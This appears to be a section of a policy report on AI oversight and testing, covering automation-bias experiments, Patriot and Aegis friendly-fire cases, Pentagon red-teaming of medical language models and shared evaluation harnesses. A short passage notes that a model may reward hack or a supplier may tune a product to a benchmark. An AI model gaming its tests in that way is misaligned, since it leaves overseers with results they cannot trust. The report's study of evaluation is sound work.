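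The insurer could give the head of claims a veto over the chatbot, but if the claims department gets the complaints and none of the savings, its head has a reason to block even a good one. It may be better to charge the cost of complaints to the product's budget, so that one manager has to weigh them against the savings. The head of claims could then appeal to someone more senior if that manager seemed to be ignoring the evidence.

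Companies sometimes stop AI systems, but the withdrawals in Sinch's survey came after launch, when customers had already encountered the problem. There is less evidence that anyone can stop a system before launch. VentureBeat's August survey did find more support for human approval of agents' changes to live systems, which at least gives a named person the chance to refuse them.

Earlier studies of responsible-AI teams found much the same conflict between launches and safety. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed practitioners at companies that develop or use AI. The paper describes a lack of accountability, misaligned incentives, and decision-making that responded only to outside pressure. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development.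 They found that these workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. The companies rewarded staff by metrics, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on, and people who raised concerns took a considerable personal risk.

Most of these workers were in technology companies, many of which build their own products, so the findings may not fully apply to an insurer that uses another company's model. An insurer has regulators to satisfy and already employs actuaries and compliance officers whose job is to raise objections, though these staff probably know less about machine learning than the people in the studies did. The point about reorganisation does apply, at least to the Pentagon, where the CDAO's restructuring is the stated reason for leaving the posts empty.

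### The case for less central oversight

Hegseth blames the delays on oversight. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". On this view, a central reviewer sees a system's paperwork but not its use, and soldiers wait through the review for a tool that might help them. People in the field find faults quickly because the faults get in their way, so it is better to give them the tool and fix what they report.

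Delaying deployment would mean giving up the staff time that Emil Michael, the under secretary, says AI saves. He claims that a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time can be drafted with AI in five, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. By his count, GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports this rise in its headline and adds that adoption was still under 50 per cent.

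More than a million people took up GenAI.mil while the Responsible AI Division was mostly vacant. That growth also weakens one of GAO's arguments, repeated from the department, that Responsible AI speeds up adoption because people are readier to use systems they trust. Hesitation may, however, be a bigger obstacle for weapons than for office chatbots.

Some testers share part of Hegseth's view. Jane Pinelis, who led the CDAO's work on AI assurance, told the 2022 workshop that testers should replace one big test at the end with smaller, more frequent ones in different settings. She also thought test culture needed to accept more risk, since nobody can test for everything, and that much of the learning had to come after fielding. DARPA's experience with its AI-flown F-16 supports her view, although those flights had safety pilots on board.

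Field feedback helps only if somebody collects it, and three of GAO's ten respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. Users also report only the faults they notice. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, said he had told a short-staffed team with a report due to Congress to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". Such a team may also have too few people to check the report. If the model invents a figure in a table, the team may never find out, and the department will record them as satisfied with the tool.

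MeriTalk's *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI*, a 2025 trade survey of defence IT leaders, has evidence for both sides. Asked why AI projects stall, 43 per cent of respondents cited "governance and compliance blockers", almost as many as cited poor cybersecurity planning. This is the best figure in Hegseth's favour. But only 27 per cent said their organisation had an approved framework for governing AI, so some projects may have stalled because nobody had decided what the rules were, and removing reviewers wouldn't fix that. The survey also found that 88 per cent thought their organisation was more likely to start a new pilot than to expand an existing one, so getting permission to start was evidently not the main difficulty.

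None of this evidence compares similar units with and without central review. Until someone does, the decision to use central review should probably depend on how often a failure would occur and how bad it would be. A clerk soon notices that a model writes clumsy emails, so a central office has little to add. At the depot, while the mechanics still inspected the trucks, one with a dangerous defect got out about once every five years. With a monthly cycle of fielding and feedback, the mechanics would have had one bad truck to learn from over some 60 models.

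## What operators and managers understand about AI failure

The depot's mechanics stopped inspecting brakes because the summaries were nearly always right. Suppose ten mechanics share the 200 summaries a week. Each reads 20, and since the model omits a fault from 1 in every 500, each mechanic gets a summary with an omission about once every six months. A mechanic who opens the full log every time will lose working time and find nothing wrong for months, so giving up the checks seems sensible. Such a tool is worth having because it saves effort, but that also tempts people to hand over their judgment, as Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes of military AI.

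Automation bias can lead to an *error of omission*, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, or an *error of commission*, in which someone follows the machine's wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate model can therefore lead to worse outcomes. At the depot, a new model might halve the number of dropped brake and steering faults from two a year to one. But if the mechanics used to find nine in ten of the dropped faults on inspection and now find none, five times as many dangerous vehicles leave the depot.

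### An experiment with 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use advice in a military task. Polling firms recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They played five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to decide and could not see every feature clearly.

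In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, but the researchers had randomised whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also gave each participant a score for AI background, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

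The result is suggestive, but the top of the curve rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The curve also measures how often people switched, whether the advice was right or wrong, and switching is often sensible. Participants got an average of 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. If someone that accurate believes that the algorithm is right 90 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes independently of theirs, they should expect it to be right in about 89 per cent of disagreements, and so should switch. Some of the people at the peak of the curve may have switched because they doubted their own eyesight rather than out of overconfidence about AI.

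### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 West Point cadets, who will become US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the picture.

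Across all trials, including those in which the AI was right, the comparison group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0 per cent of the time, and the cadets did so 3.9 per cent of the time. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rates at 18.2 and 8.3 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the gap, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also more often male than the comparison group, took the survey three years later, and got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent. People who can identify aircraft themselves need less advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, but other differences between people who choose a military academy and people who don't could still explain it.

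AI background itself did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that teaching people about AI protects them. However, the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the larger survey. Neither experiment covered errors of omission, which matter most at the depot.

### Distrust after an error

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite mistake, in which people reject a tool that is more reliable than their own judgment. It can begin with one visible error, because people remember a failure better than the hundreds of correct answers before it. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2014 study by Alvarado-Valencia and Barrero as finding that distrust grows after a system fails, even if the system is normally very reliable.

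Suppose a clerk used to summarise the depot's logs and dropped a fault in 1 of every 100. After a near-accident on the road, the commander bans the model and brings the clerk back. Dropped faults rise from about 21 a year to 104. But Chong and colleagues (2022), whom Horowitz and Kahn quote, found that users of a poor AI system often blamed themselves for its mistakes and kept relying on it.

Operators sometimes refuse a tool for good reason rather than out of bias. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a January 2021 workshop at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the Pentagon, describes DARPA's repeated attempts to automate air operations planning. The tools never became part of the official planning system. According to anecdotal accounts, a main reason was that operators did not understand or trust the plans. An officer who can't tell why a plan sends a tanker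 aircraft to a particular place may be right to reject it.

The West Point experiment is weak evidence on this point. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. But that figure is probably too high. The 702 people in the comparison group played five easy rounds each, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 trials. This is close to the 1,592 that Kahn and colleagues count, so their count seems to include trials in which the participant had already given the answer the AI then recommended. A participant who was right from the start and didn't switch would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

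### Good prose and ordinary software

A language model can write a clear page whether or not the content is true. This can mislead readers, who often judge a text by how well it reads. That habit works tolerably well with human authors, because someone who can write clearly about brake wear has usually worked with brakes. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of language models citing articles that don't exist and attributing them to real authors or journals. Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers generated by ChatGPT because so many contained subtle errors.

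These examples show that fluent text can be wrong, but not how much fluency increases people's trust. The depot could measure that with fifty summaries that each omit a fault. It would write a polished and a clumsy version of each, give every mechanic one version at random, and count how often the mechanic opened the log. If mechanics checked the clumsy versions more often, they would be using the quality of the prose to judge the condition of the brakes. The aircraft experiments can't measure this effect because the adviser only recommended an answer. A chatbot on GenAI.mil can also give reasons for its answer, which may make a wrong one more convincing or may give an attentive reader something to check.

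Experience with ordinary software can mislead managers too. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a Patriot air-defence battery whose computer lost precision in tracking missiles after running continuously for a long time. The fault had a single cause, which technical specialists knew, and they had written a patch that would have removed it. They gave the patch low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without a reboot.

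When a language model omits a brake fault from its summary of a log, there may be no line of code to correct. The model may summarise the same log properly on a second attempt, and retraining that fixes this omission may cause others. A manager who hears that the supplier has "fixed" the problem may ask for a demonstration on the same log, but running the new model on several thousand old logs would be more useful.

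People also overestimated software before AI was common. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters on the evidence of a faulty accounting system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) attributes this partly to a belief that such systems were infallible. Senior people are not necessarily better informed about AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an automation expert who had just worked at the US highway safety agency calls the lack of technical comprehension across industry and government "appalling".

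### An average and the next case

A manager who reads that the depot's model is 99.8 per cent accurate may assume that the next summary has a 99.8 per cent chance of being complete. Suppose one log in ten is unusually long, and the model drops a fault in 1.1 per cent of the long logs and 0.1 per cent of the others. The average is still 0.2 per cent, but a mechanic is eleven times as likely to be missing a fault when working from the summary of a long log. Long logs probably also belong to the vehicles with the most faults.

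In both aircraft experiments, a general statement about the adviser's quality influenced particular decisions. Participants in the nine-country survey were more likely to switch when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and the increase was about 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. The effect was larger among the cadets, who switched in 8.5 per cent of trials with a "tested" adviser and 4.6 per cent with one still in testing.

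Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be true in a real unit if the description were accurate and the testing covered the conditions at hand. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A trained officer may therefore give considerable weight to the word "tested", so anyone who calls a system tested should also state what the tests covered.

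### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the army's Patriot and the navy's Aegis, two air-defence systems that work in similar ways but belong to services with different habits. Both can track aircraft and missiles, identify threats and, in their most automatic mode, fire unless a person stops them.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot because a crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Training emphasised rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Crews developed a habit of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, and in two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft. Three people died. In some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement,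 but this added little protection even though the crew formally had control.

The navy wanted its crews to make the decisions. Several sailors took part in identifying each contact, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. Crews can also make mistakes. In 1988, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had been warned of an attack that weekend, reported a military aircraft descending and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

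Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create a bias towards the machine or the human. The comparison supports this, but because the accidents happened 15 years apart, it can't establish which policy is safer. Ding instead attributes accidents with the same systems to a disconnect between military users and the contractors who write their software. On his account, involving operators in the design would help more than training them to work with the finished system.

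*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls AI's brittleness and opacity design problems rather than operator problems, and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. "Largely fixed" is too strong, since the army and navy gave their crews different roles with similar equipment. But training cannot fully make up for a bad design. In 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, although the computer was warning them of it. The cockpit had presented so many alerts at once that even professionals could not work out what was happening.

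### How to test trust

The CDAO introduced its test frameworks in 2024 as a way of "building trust" in AI systems. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook uses a more careful term, "calibrated trust", which it tells testers to examine. A user's trust is calibrated if they rely on a system as far as its performance justifies, so more trust isn't always better. Testers following the CDAO's guidance on human systems integration, one of its four kinds of testing, therefore compare analysts' reliance on a system with the system's performance in the same conditions.

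Comparing only how often the analyst accepts the drone's reports with how often those reports are right can mislead. Suppose the tank-spotting drone flies over snow and reports 100 tanks, of which 70 are real. The analyst accepts 70 reports, so reliance seems to match performance. But if the analyst picked those 70 at random, they would probably include about 21 false reports, and the analyst would have rejected about 21 real tanks. That makes about 42 mistakes, whereas accepting every report would have produced only 30. Testers therefore need to record which reports the analyst accepted, and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. They should keep these counts for snow, summer and bad light individually, because an analyst who learned to trust the drone in summer may still trust it in winter.

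The depot could run a similar test during ordinary work. Every two weeks, a supervisor would remove a fault from one of each mechanic's summaries, see whether the mechanic noticed the omission, and make sure the mechanic knew about the fault before the vehicle left. Each mechanic would then see a planted omission in every 40 summaries, compared with a natural one in every 500, which would also give them a reason to keep checking.

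ARLIS recommends asking whether a tool solves the right problem for its users, whether it makes their work easier or harder, and whether they rely on it appropriately. The second question matters because managers often assume that automation frees an operator's time. ARLIS warns that the operator may have to supervise and correct the machine while taking on extra tasks. For example, a mechanic whose quota rises when AI summaries are introduced has less time to read the logs.

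Before relying on a tool, operators need to know what it can do and in which conditions. ARLIS suggests it may be even more important for them to know where it is still weak and how far to trust it in the current situation. Telling the mechanics that the model leaves out more faults when a log is long is more useful than explaining how language models work. But ARLIS also expects users to push a tool past its limits, sometimes knowingly, so instructions should cover how to recover. At the depot, that could mean recalling every vehicle whose log was over a certain length.

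### Training 1.7 million people

Militaries have at least accepted that operators need training. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that asks states to train people to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. At West Point, all cadets learn to work with AI as part of a multi-year course of study, alongside military training in decision-making.

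The Pentagon can't give most of its AI users anything like that. Teaching GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users a single session in groups of thirty would take about 57,000 classes. The department's small Responsible AI staff could not teach that many, and because the models change monthly, any lesson about a particular model's weaknesses would soon be out of date. Google's sessions with the CDAO can help people start using the tools, but getting a good draft out of Gemini is a different skill from recognizing when the draft is likely to be wrong.

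Horowitz and Kahn's survey gives some reason to worry about training that only makes people familiar with AI. They measured familiarity by whether participants had heard about AI from friends, the news or other sources. The least familiar participants had a 19 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 29 per cent as familiarity increased, and was still 22 per cent for the most familiar. It rose less with tested knowledge, from 22 to 25 per cent, and then fell to 16. The survey compared different people, so it can't show that a course would change how likely anyone is to switch.

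Warnings are cheaper than courses, but people get used to ignoring them. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. People who know how the system should be used can also be inattentive. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote an email from the weeks before the crash in which Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, admitted that he had missed exits because he was busy with emails and calls while Autopilot drove, which he called "not a recommended use".

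After regulators examined nearly a thousand crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. Drivers received no training, only a written summary they could easily skip. The update also suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, which is more promising because it doesn't rely on anyone reading a notice, although four months later regulators opened an investigation into the update's effect. The depot equivalent would be a job sheet that the mechanic can't close without entering the fault codes from the original log.

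Companies that buy AI literacy courses also need a way to tell whether the training works. A quiz measures what people remember, and a satisfaction survey measures whether they enjoyed the day. The home insurer could instead choose half of its claims handlers at random to take the course first, then give all of them the same 100 chatbot answers to review, 20 of them wrong. Suppose untrained handlers catch 12 of the wrong answers and needlessly reject 4 of the 80 right ones, while trained handlers catch 16 but reject 20. The training company could truthfully advertise that trained handlers caught a third more errors, but they also made 24 mistakes in total instead of 12, because the course mainly taught them to be suspicious.

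The insurer might still want the course. If a misled customer costs it £150 and a needless rejection costs £5 of a handler's time, the four extra catches save £600 and the sixteen extra rejections cost £80. An air-defence crew couldn't accept extra rejections so easily, since rejecting a correct warning could be as deadly as accepting a false one. Either organisation should repeat the test a few months later, when its staff have gone back to working with a tool that is nearly always right.

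## Joint testing, shared tools and exchange of staff

When safety researchers test a system together with a home insurer's claims handlers, they can ask the handlers what a wrong answer about cover looks like, and the handlers can ask them how to search for wrong answers systematically. Written guidance can describe the search, but whoever writes it has to guess which failures would hurt the reader.

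Suppose a researcher spends a week at the army depot. She suggests rewording old logs to see whether the model still catches the faults. A mechanic tells her that drivers seldom write "brake fault" and more often write that the truck "pulls left". They try that wording, and the model treats it as a minor complaint and leaves it out of the summary. The researcher didn't know the phrase, and the mechanic wouldn't have thought to test one fault in several wordings. The mechanic also learns how to test the next model, which is the kind of prior knowledge Cohen and Levinthal think organisations need.

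### The Pentagon's medical pilot

In autumn 2024 the CDAO and the Pentagon's health officials completed a red-teaming exercise run by Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services, according to Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). They compared three popular language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot.

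The volunteer participants wrote exchanges that resembled their real work but used fictional patients, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’*. The exercise produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. A spokesperson said some of the biases were demographic but gave no examples. A clinician could test for such a bias by describing the same chest pain in a man of 50 and a woman of 50 and comparing the advice.

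The total of 800 is hard to interpret because the department didn't say how many attempts the participants made. If each of 200 people made 20 attempts, one attempt in five produced a finding. If each made 200, one in fifty did. Several people may also have reported the same fault.

The organisers hid the models' names during the exercise to prevent bias. When DefenseScoop asked for the names afterwards, the spokesperson cited this precaution and didn't give them. A civilian hospital therefore can't use the results to choose a model, although the choice can matter a lot. Zakharov, Gil and colleagues, some of whom work for the healthcare AI company John Snow Labs, tested 11 models on 690 clinical scenarios, and the average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984.

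It is also unclear what the department changed because of the findings. The CDAO planned to turn them into benchmark datasets for judging future products, and was writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run similar exercises. The acting head of military health affairs said the findings would help shape policy. None of the announcements describes a product that the department rejected, delayed or altered because of the findings, but both uses were still prospective, so there may have been no product to withdraw.

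The datasets could be the most useful result, because testers can take the question that led to a clinician's finding about one model and put it to every later model. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh et al., 2025) describes a workshop that did something similar. Clinicians helped find vulnerabilities that developers without clinical training might not recognise, and the team then checked every model in the workshop for each one.

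Datasets also save people's time. The pilot averaged 100 testers for each of its two uses. The Military Health System had counted more than 120 AI projects by January 2024, and if each needed that many testers, the department would have to find more than 12,000, though many of the projects probably don't use language models.

### Scale AI's evaluation sets

In February 2024 the CDAO had already given Scale AI, a San Francisco firm, a one-year contract to develop a way of testing language models, including test data for military staff work. One intended use of the models was organising the findings of after-action reports, in which units record what went well or badly.

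DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* reports that people from inside the Defense Department would help write questions and good answers to them, and several layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as one from a human in the military. Scale would reserve these "holdout datasets" for testing, run existing models on them, and write model cards recording where each model performed well and where it would probably start to fail. Officials wanted to automate as much of this as possible so they could test new models on arrival. Eventually, a model in use would send a warning if it strayed from the subjects its tests had covered.

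The military staff were essential to this plan. An engineer might like a fluent summary of a patrol's report even if it left out a radio failure, but an officer who has lost contact with a patrol would probably reject it.

Neither Scale nor the department appears to have published the datasets or the results. Keeping the datasets private is reasonable because publication would spoil them as tests, but withholding the results is harder to justify. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the work as a pilot and criticises the department for still lacking standardised, enforceable AI safety benchmarks. It recommends that the department lead the testing instead of its vendors.

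Scale AI sells military AI as well as testing it. Its Defense Llama, based on Meta's Llama 3, is meant for planning operations and analysing targets, according to the company's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils Defense Llama large language model* (2024), a company representative traced the product partly to Scale's testing and experiments with military commands and a Marine Corps school. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Thunderforge Project* (2025) says that Thunderforge, a military decision-making system, will use Scale's testing expertise as well as its software.

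There is no public evidence that Scale trained a product on the test questions. Watching officers reject bad answers should help a company build a better product, which is a benefit of working together. But the company also knows what kind of questions its rivals' models will face, so a high score for its own model is weaker evidence. The department could have another organisation write and hold the questions it uses to compare Scale's products with others.

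### Shared test software

A *test harness* is software that feeds test cases to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. Organisations that share one don't each have to build their own. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness designed for the Pentagon's operational test office and a simple prototype of it.

Freeman and colleagues applied the design to models that classify radio signals and to language models. The harness for classifiers was fairly straightforward because open-source tools were widely available. The one for language models needed more research into measures, data and how to balance results from tasks with competing aims. For example, a short summary of a maintenance log is quick to read but more likely to leave out a fault. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't distinguish a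 language model from a system built around one, which matters to any deployer with its own scaffold.

They advised the department to keep private test data because developers will probably train on anything public. If a model can answer 70 per cent of a type of question but has memorised 300 of the 1,000 questions in a test, it gets those 300 right, plus 490 of the other 700, and scores 79 per cent instead of 70. The project released training material and a program that generates artificial radio data. Its summary doesn't report any unit using the prototype to decide whether to field a system.

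Software for testing AI against adversarial inputs has spread further. GARD, a DARPA programme on defending AI against deception, supported work on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences that began at IBM. IBM then adapted the library for JATIC, the CDAO's toolset for testers. A tester can therefore run known attacks on a tank detector without programming them from research papers. But the library's inclusion in JATIC doesn't show how many test teams use it, or whether any has kept a detector out of service because of the results.

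Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's test software, has been free for anyone to use since 2024. A user supplies a dataset of questions, a "solver" that answers them and a "scorer" that marks the answers. The insurer could load its 500 test questions and connect its chatbot as the solver. But Inspect's best-known users are researchers, evaluators and developers. This may be because programming is seldom a deployer's hardest problem. The insurer would still need its claims handlers to decide which answers count as failures.

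A Pentagon plan also covers this harder part. In March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies asked companies to propose an evaluation harness and government-specific benchmarks. The project, MYSTIC DEPOT, is meant to test any supplier's AI at several levels of classification, including on computers cut off from outside networks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). It would also simulate communications failures and run automated red-teaming. The request suggests that whatever Scale delivered hadn't fully met the need.

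Bidders must explain how they would identify what users need and break military work into measurable tasks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that their benchmarks must also resist gaming. Gaming could mean that a model reward hacks or that a supplier tunes its product to the test, and a good benchmark would withstand both.

The most useful requirement for operators is a comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together, which Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) also describes. Suppose the depot tries each arrangement on 100 trucks with brake faults. Mechanics alone find the fault in 97 trucks and the model alone finds it in 95. Mechanics with the model also find it in 95, because they no longer look for faults the model doesn't report. A test of the model alone would not show that mechanics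 find two fewer faults when they use it. Companies had until 24 March to respond, but no award appears to be public, so there is no evidence yet that the system has affected a purchase.

### NIST's evaluation platform

In July 2026 NIST launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a platform that divides the work between deployers and developers in much the same way. An organisation can submit an original dataset with a meaningful task, and NIST will measure leading models on it. Developers submit models and learn how they compare with others, but don't see the test data. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026).

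The depot could submit photographs of brake pads that its mechanics had marked as safe or worn. It wouldn't need its own machine learning researchers, and no developer could train on the photographs. The score would still cover only the model, not the mechanics who use it.

For now, the platform is too small to help many deployers. It opened with results from one model and three tests, which use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans four phases of growth and will accept very few additional tests and models in the first. It hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests and to handle controlled unclassified information, the category that GenAI.mil's cloud is authorised to hold. If the depot's photographs fall into that category, the depot will have to wait until the platform can handle them.

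In another project, NIST works directly with deployers. In March 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) test models on USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out AI. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that CAISI will help choose benchmarks and carry out hands-on tests in real federal workflows. CAISI and GSA also plan to write checklists for other agencies. GSA didn't tell FedScoop how the scoring would work or whether it would publish the results.

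Companies can join the NIST AI Consortium, formerly the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had more than 280 member organisations under its earlier name. Its six task groups cover subjects such as evaluation methods and documentation, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. Members must be able to contribute expertise, products, data or models. The insurer might qualify by contributing its customers' questions. A deployer that knows little about AI and has no data to share probably has the most to learn, but would find it harder to join.

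### People who change sides

A secondment lends an employee to another organisation for a fixed period. A researcher on secondment to the depot could see how mechanics use the summaries. The depot would keep the test methods if someone there learned them before the researcher left.

Some of the best-known staff moves from AI laboratories have been to bodies that evaluate models rather than deploy them. Paul Christiano, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, moved the other way and joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves help evaluators and developers understand each other. Deployers benefit only if the evaluators then work with them, as CAISI has agreed to do with the General Services Administration.

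In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four senior technologists, including executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, as part-time lieutenant colonels. Their job was to advise on adopting technology, not to test it, and some of their employers had products to sell to the army.

Short meetings are easier to arrange. The CDAO encouraged personnel to work with people from technology companies at a four-day hackathon in June 2026. In a few days, engineers can learn that a clerk's job differs from what they had imagined. But the event's stated purpose was to build working software for the department's priority projects, and a program that works in a demonstration may fail in ways that nobody has had time to look for.

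Evaluators can also work inside a company for months or years, as US bank examiners already do at the largest banks. An AI evaluator embedded at a developer could see test results that the system card leaves out, although deployers would learn of them only if the evaluator could pass them on. At the insurer, an embedded evaluator might notice that the product manager sets the release threshold after seeing the results, which no test of the chatbot would reveal. Embedded evaluators may come to sympathise with the people they work beside, so the insurer shouldn't control their pay or decide how long they stay.

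### Practices agreed across four delegations

Experts from rival countries can agree, at least in writing, on how to test military AI. In December 2024, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed 22 model practices after nearly two years of discussion. They met in a "track 2" dialogue, an unofficial forum whose participants can't commit their governments. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the result.

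Several practices would help a tester directly. Test data should match the conditions of actual use as closely as possible, and test plans should identify catastrophic errors and ways to prevent them. Testers should examine the whole system as well as its parts, and pay special attention to how developers train and adapt language models. Before a system moves to a new setting, somebody should look for new hazards. For the tank-spotting drone, that means checking how well it works over snow before sending it north.

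The practices call for attention to the known limitations of language models but don't mention reward hacking or evaluation awareness. They are also not binding. The experts urged states to follow the precautionary principle until they had more experience with military AI, which means proceeding cautiously when a system's effects are unknown or disputed. In his memo of January 2026, Hegseth took nearly the opposite view. The experts also asked governments to share lessons and publish parts of their testing methods, which is difficult when the tests are secret.

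### Secrecy, objections and shortages

Classified data can stop a joint test from starting. Researchers need a security clearance to see the logs of a secret vehicle, and even with one they may be unable to publish their findings. The depot could write artificial logs for outsiders, but these might not reproduce the odd phrases and missing details that cause the model to fail.

Secrecy can also stop deployers from learning what a test measured. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Because the assessment is classified, a power company might receive a model early without knowing what the government had tested. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards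 Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it didn't disclose the document or the measures (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It later withheld key documents from a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House could describe in general terms what the tests cover without revealing the test questions, which need to stay secret.

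Some researchers choose not to help the military. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. A researcher who opposes a weapon may refuse to test it even if the test would make it safer, because a successful test also makes the weapon easier to field. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues for more involvement by researchers, on the grounds that the people best able to judge how these systems behave have had little say in the rules. It also warns that classified funding restricts publication and international collaboration, and that military programmes often recruit civilian researchers without clear disclosure or a way to opt out. An offer of military work that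 states its purpose and lets people leave might therefore attract some who would otherwise refuse.

Researchers willing to help with joint testing are scarce. Most posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division were empty early in 2026, and classified tests need people with both technical skills and a clearance. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers for money. Using them would help with both clearances and conflicts of interest. Their engineers would still need help from people who know the work, such as a mechanic who can explain what "pulls left" means, and the depot would have to spare that mechanic from repairing trucks.

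## What deployers learn from incidents

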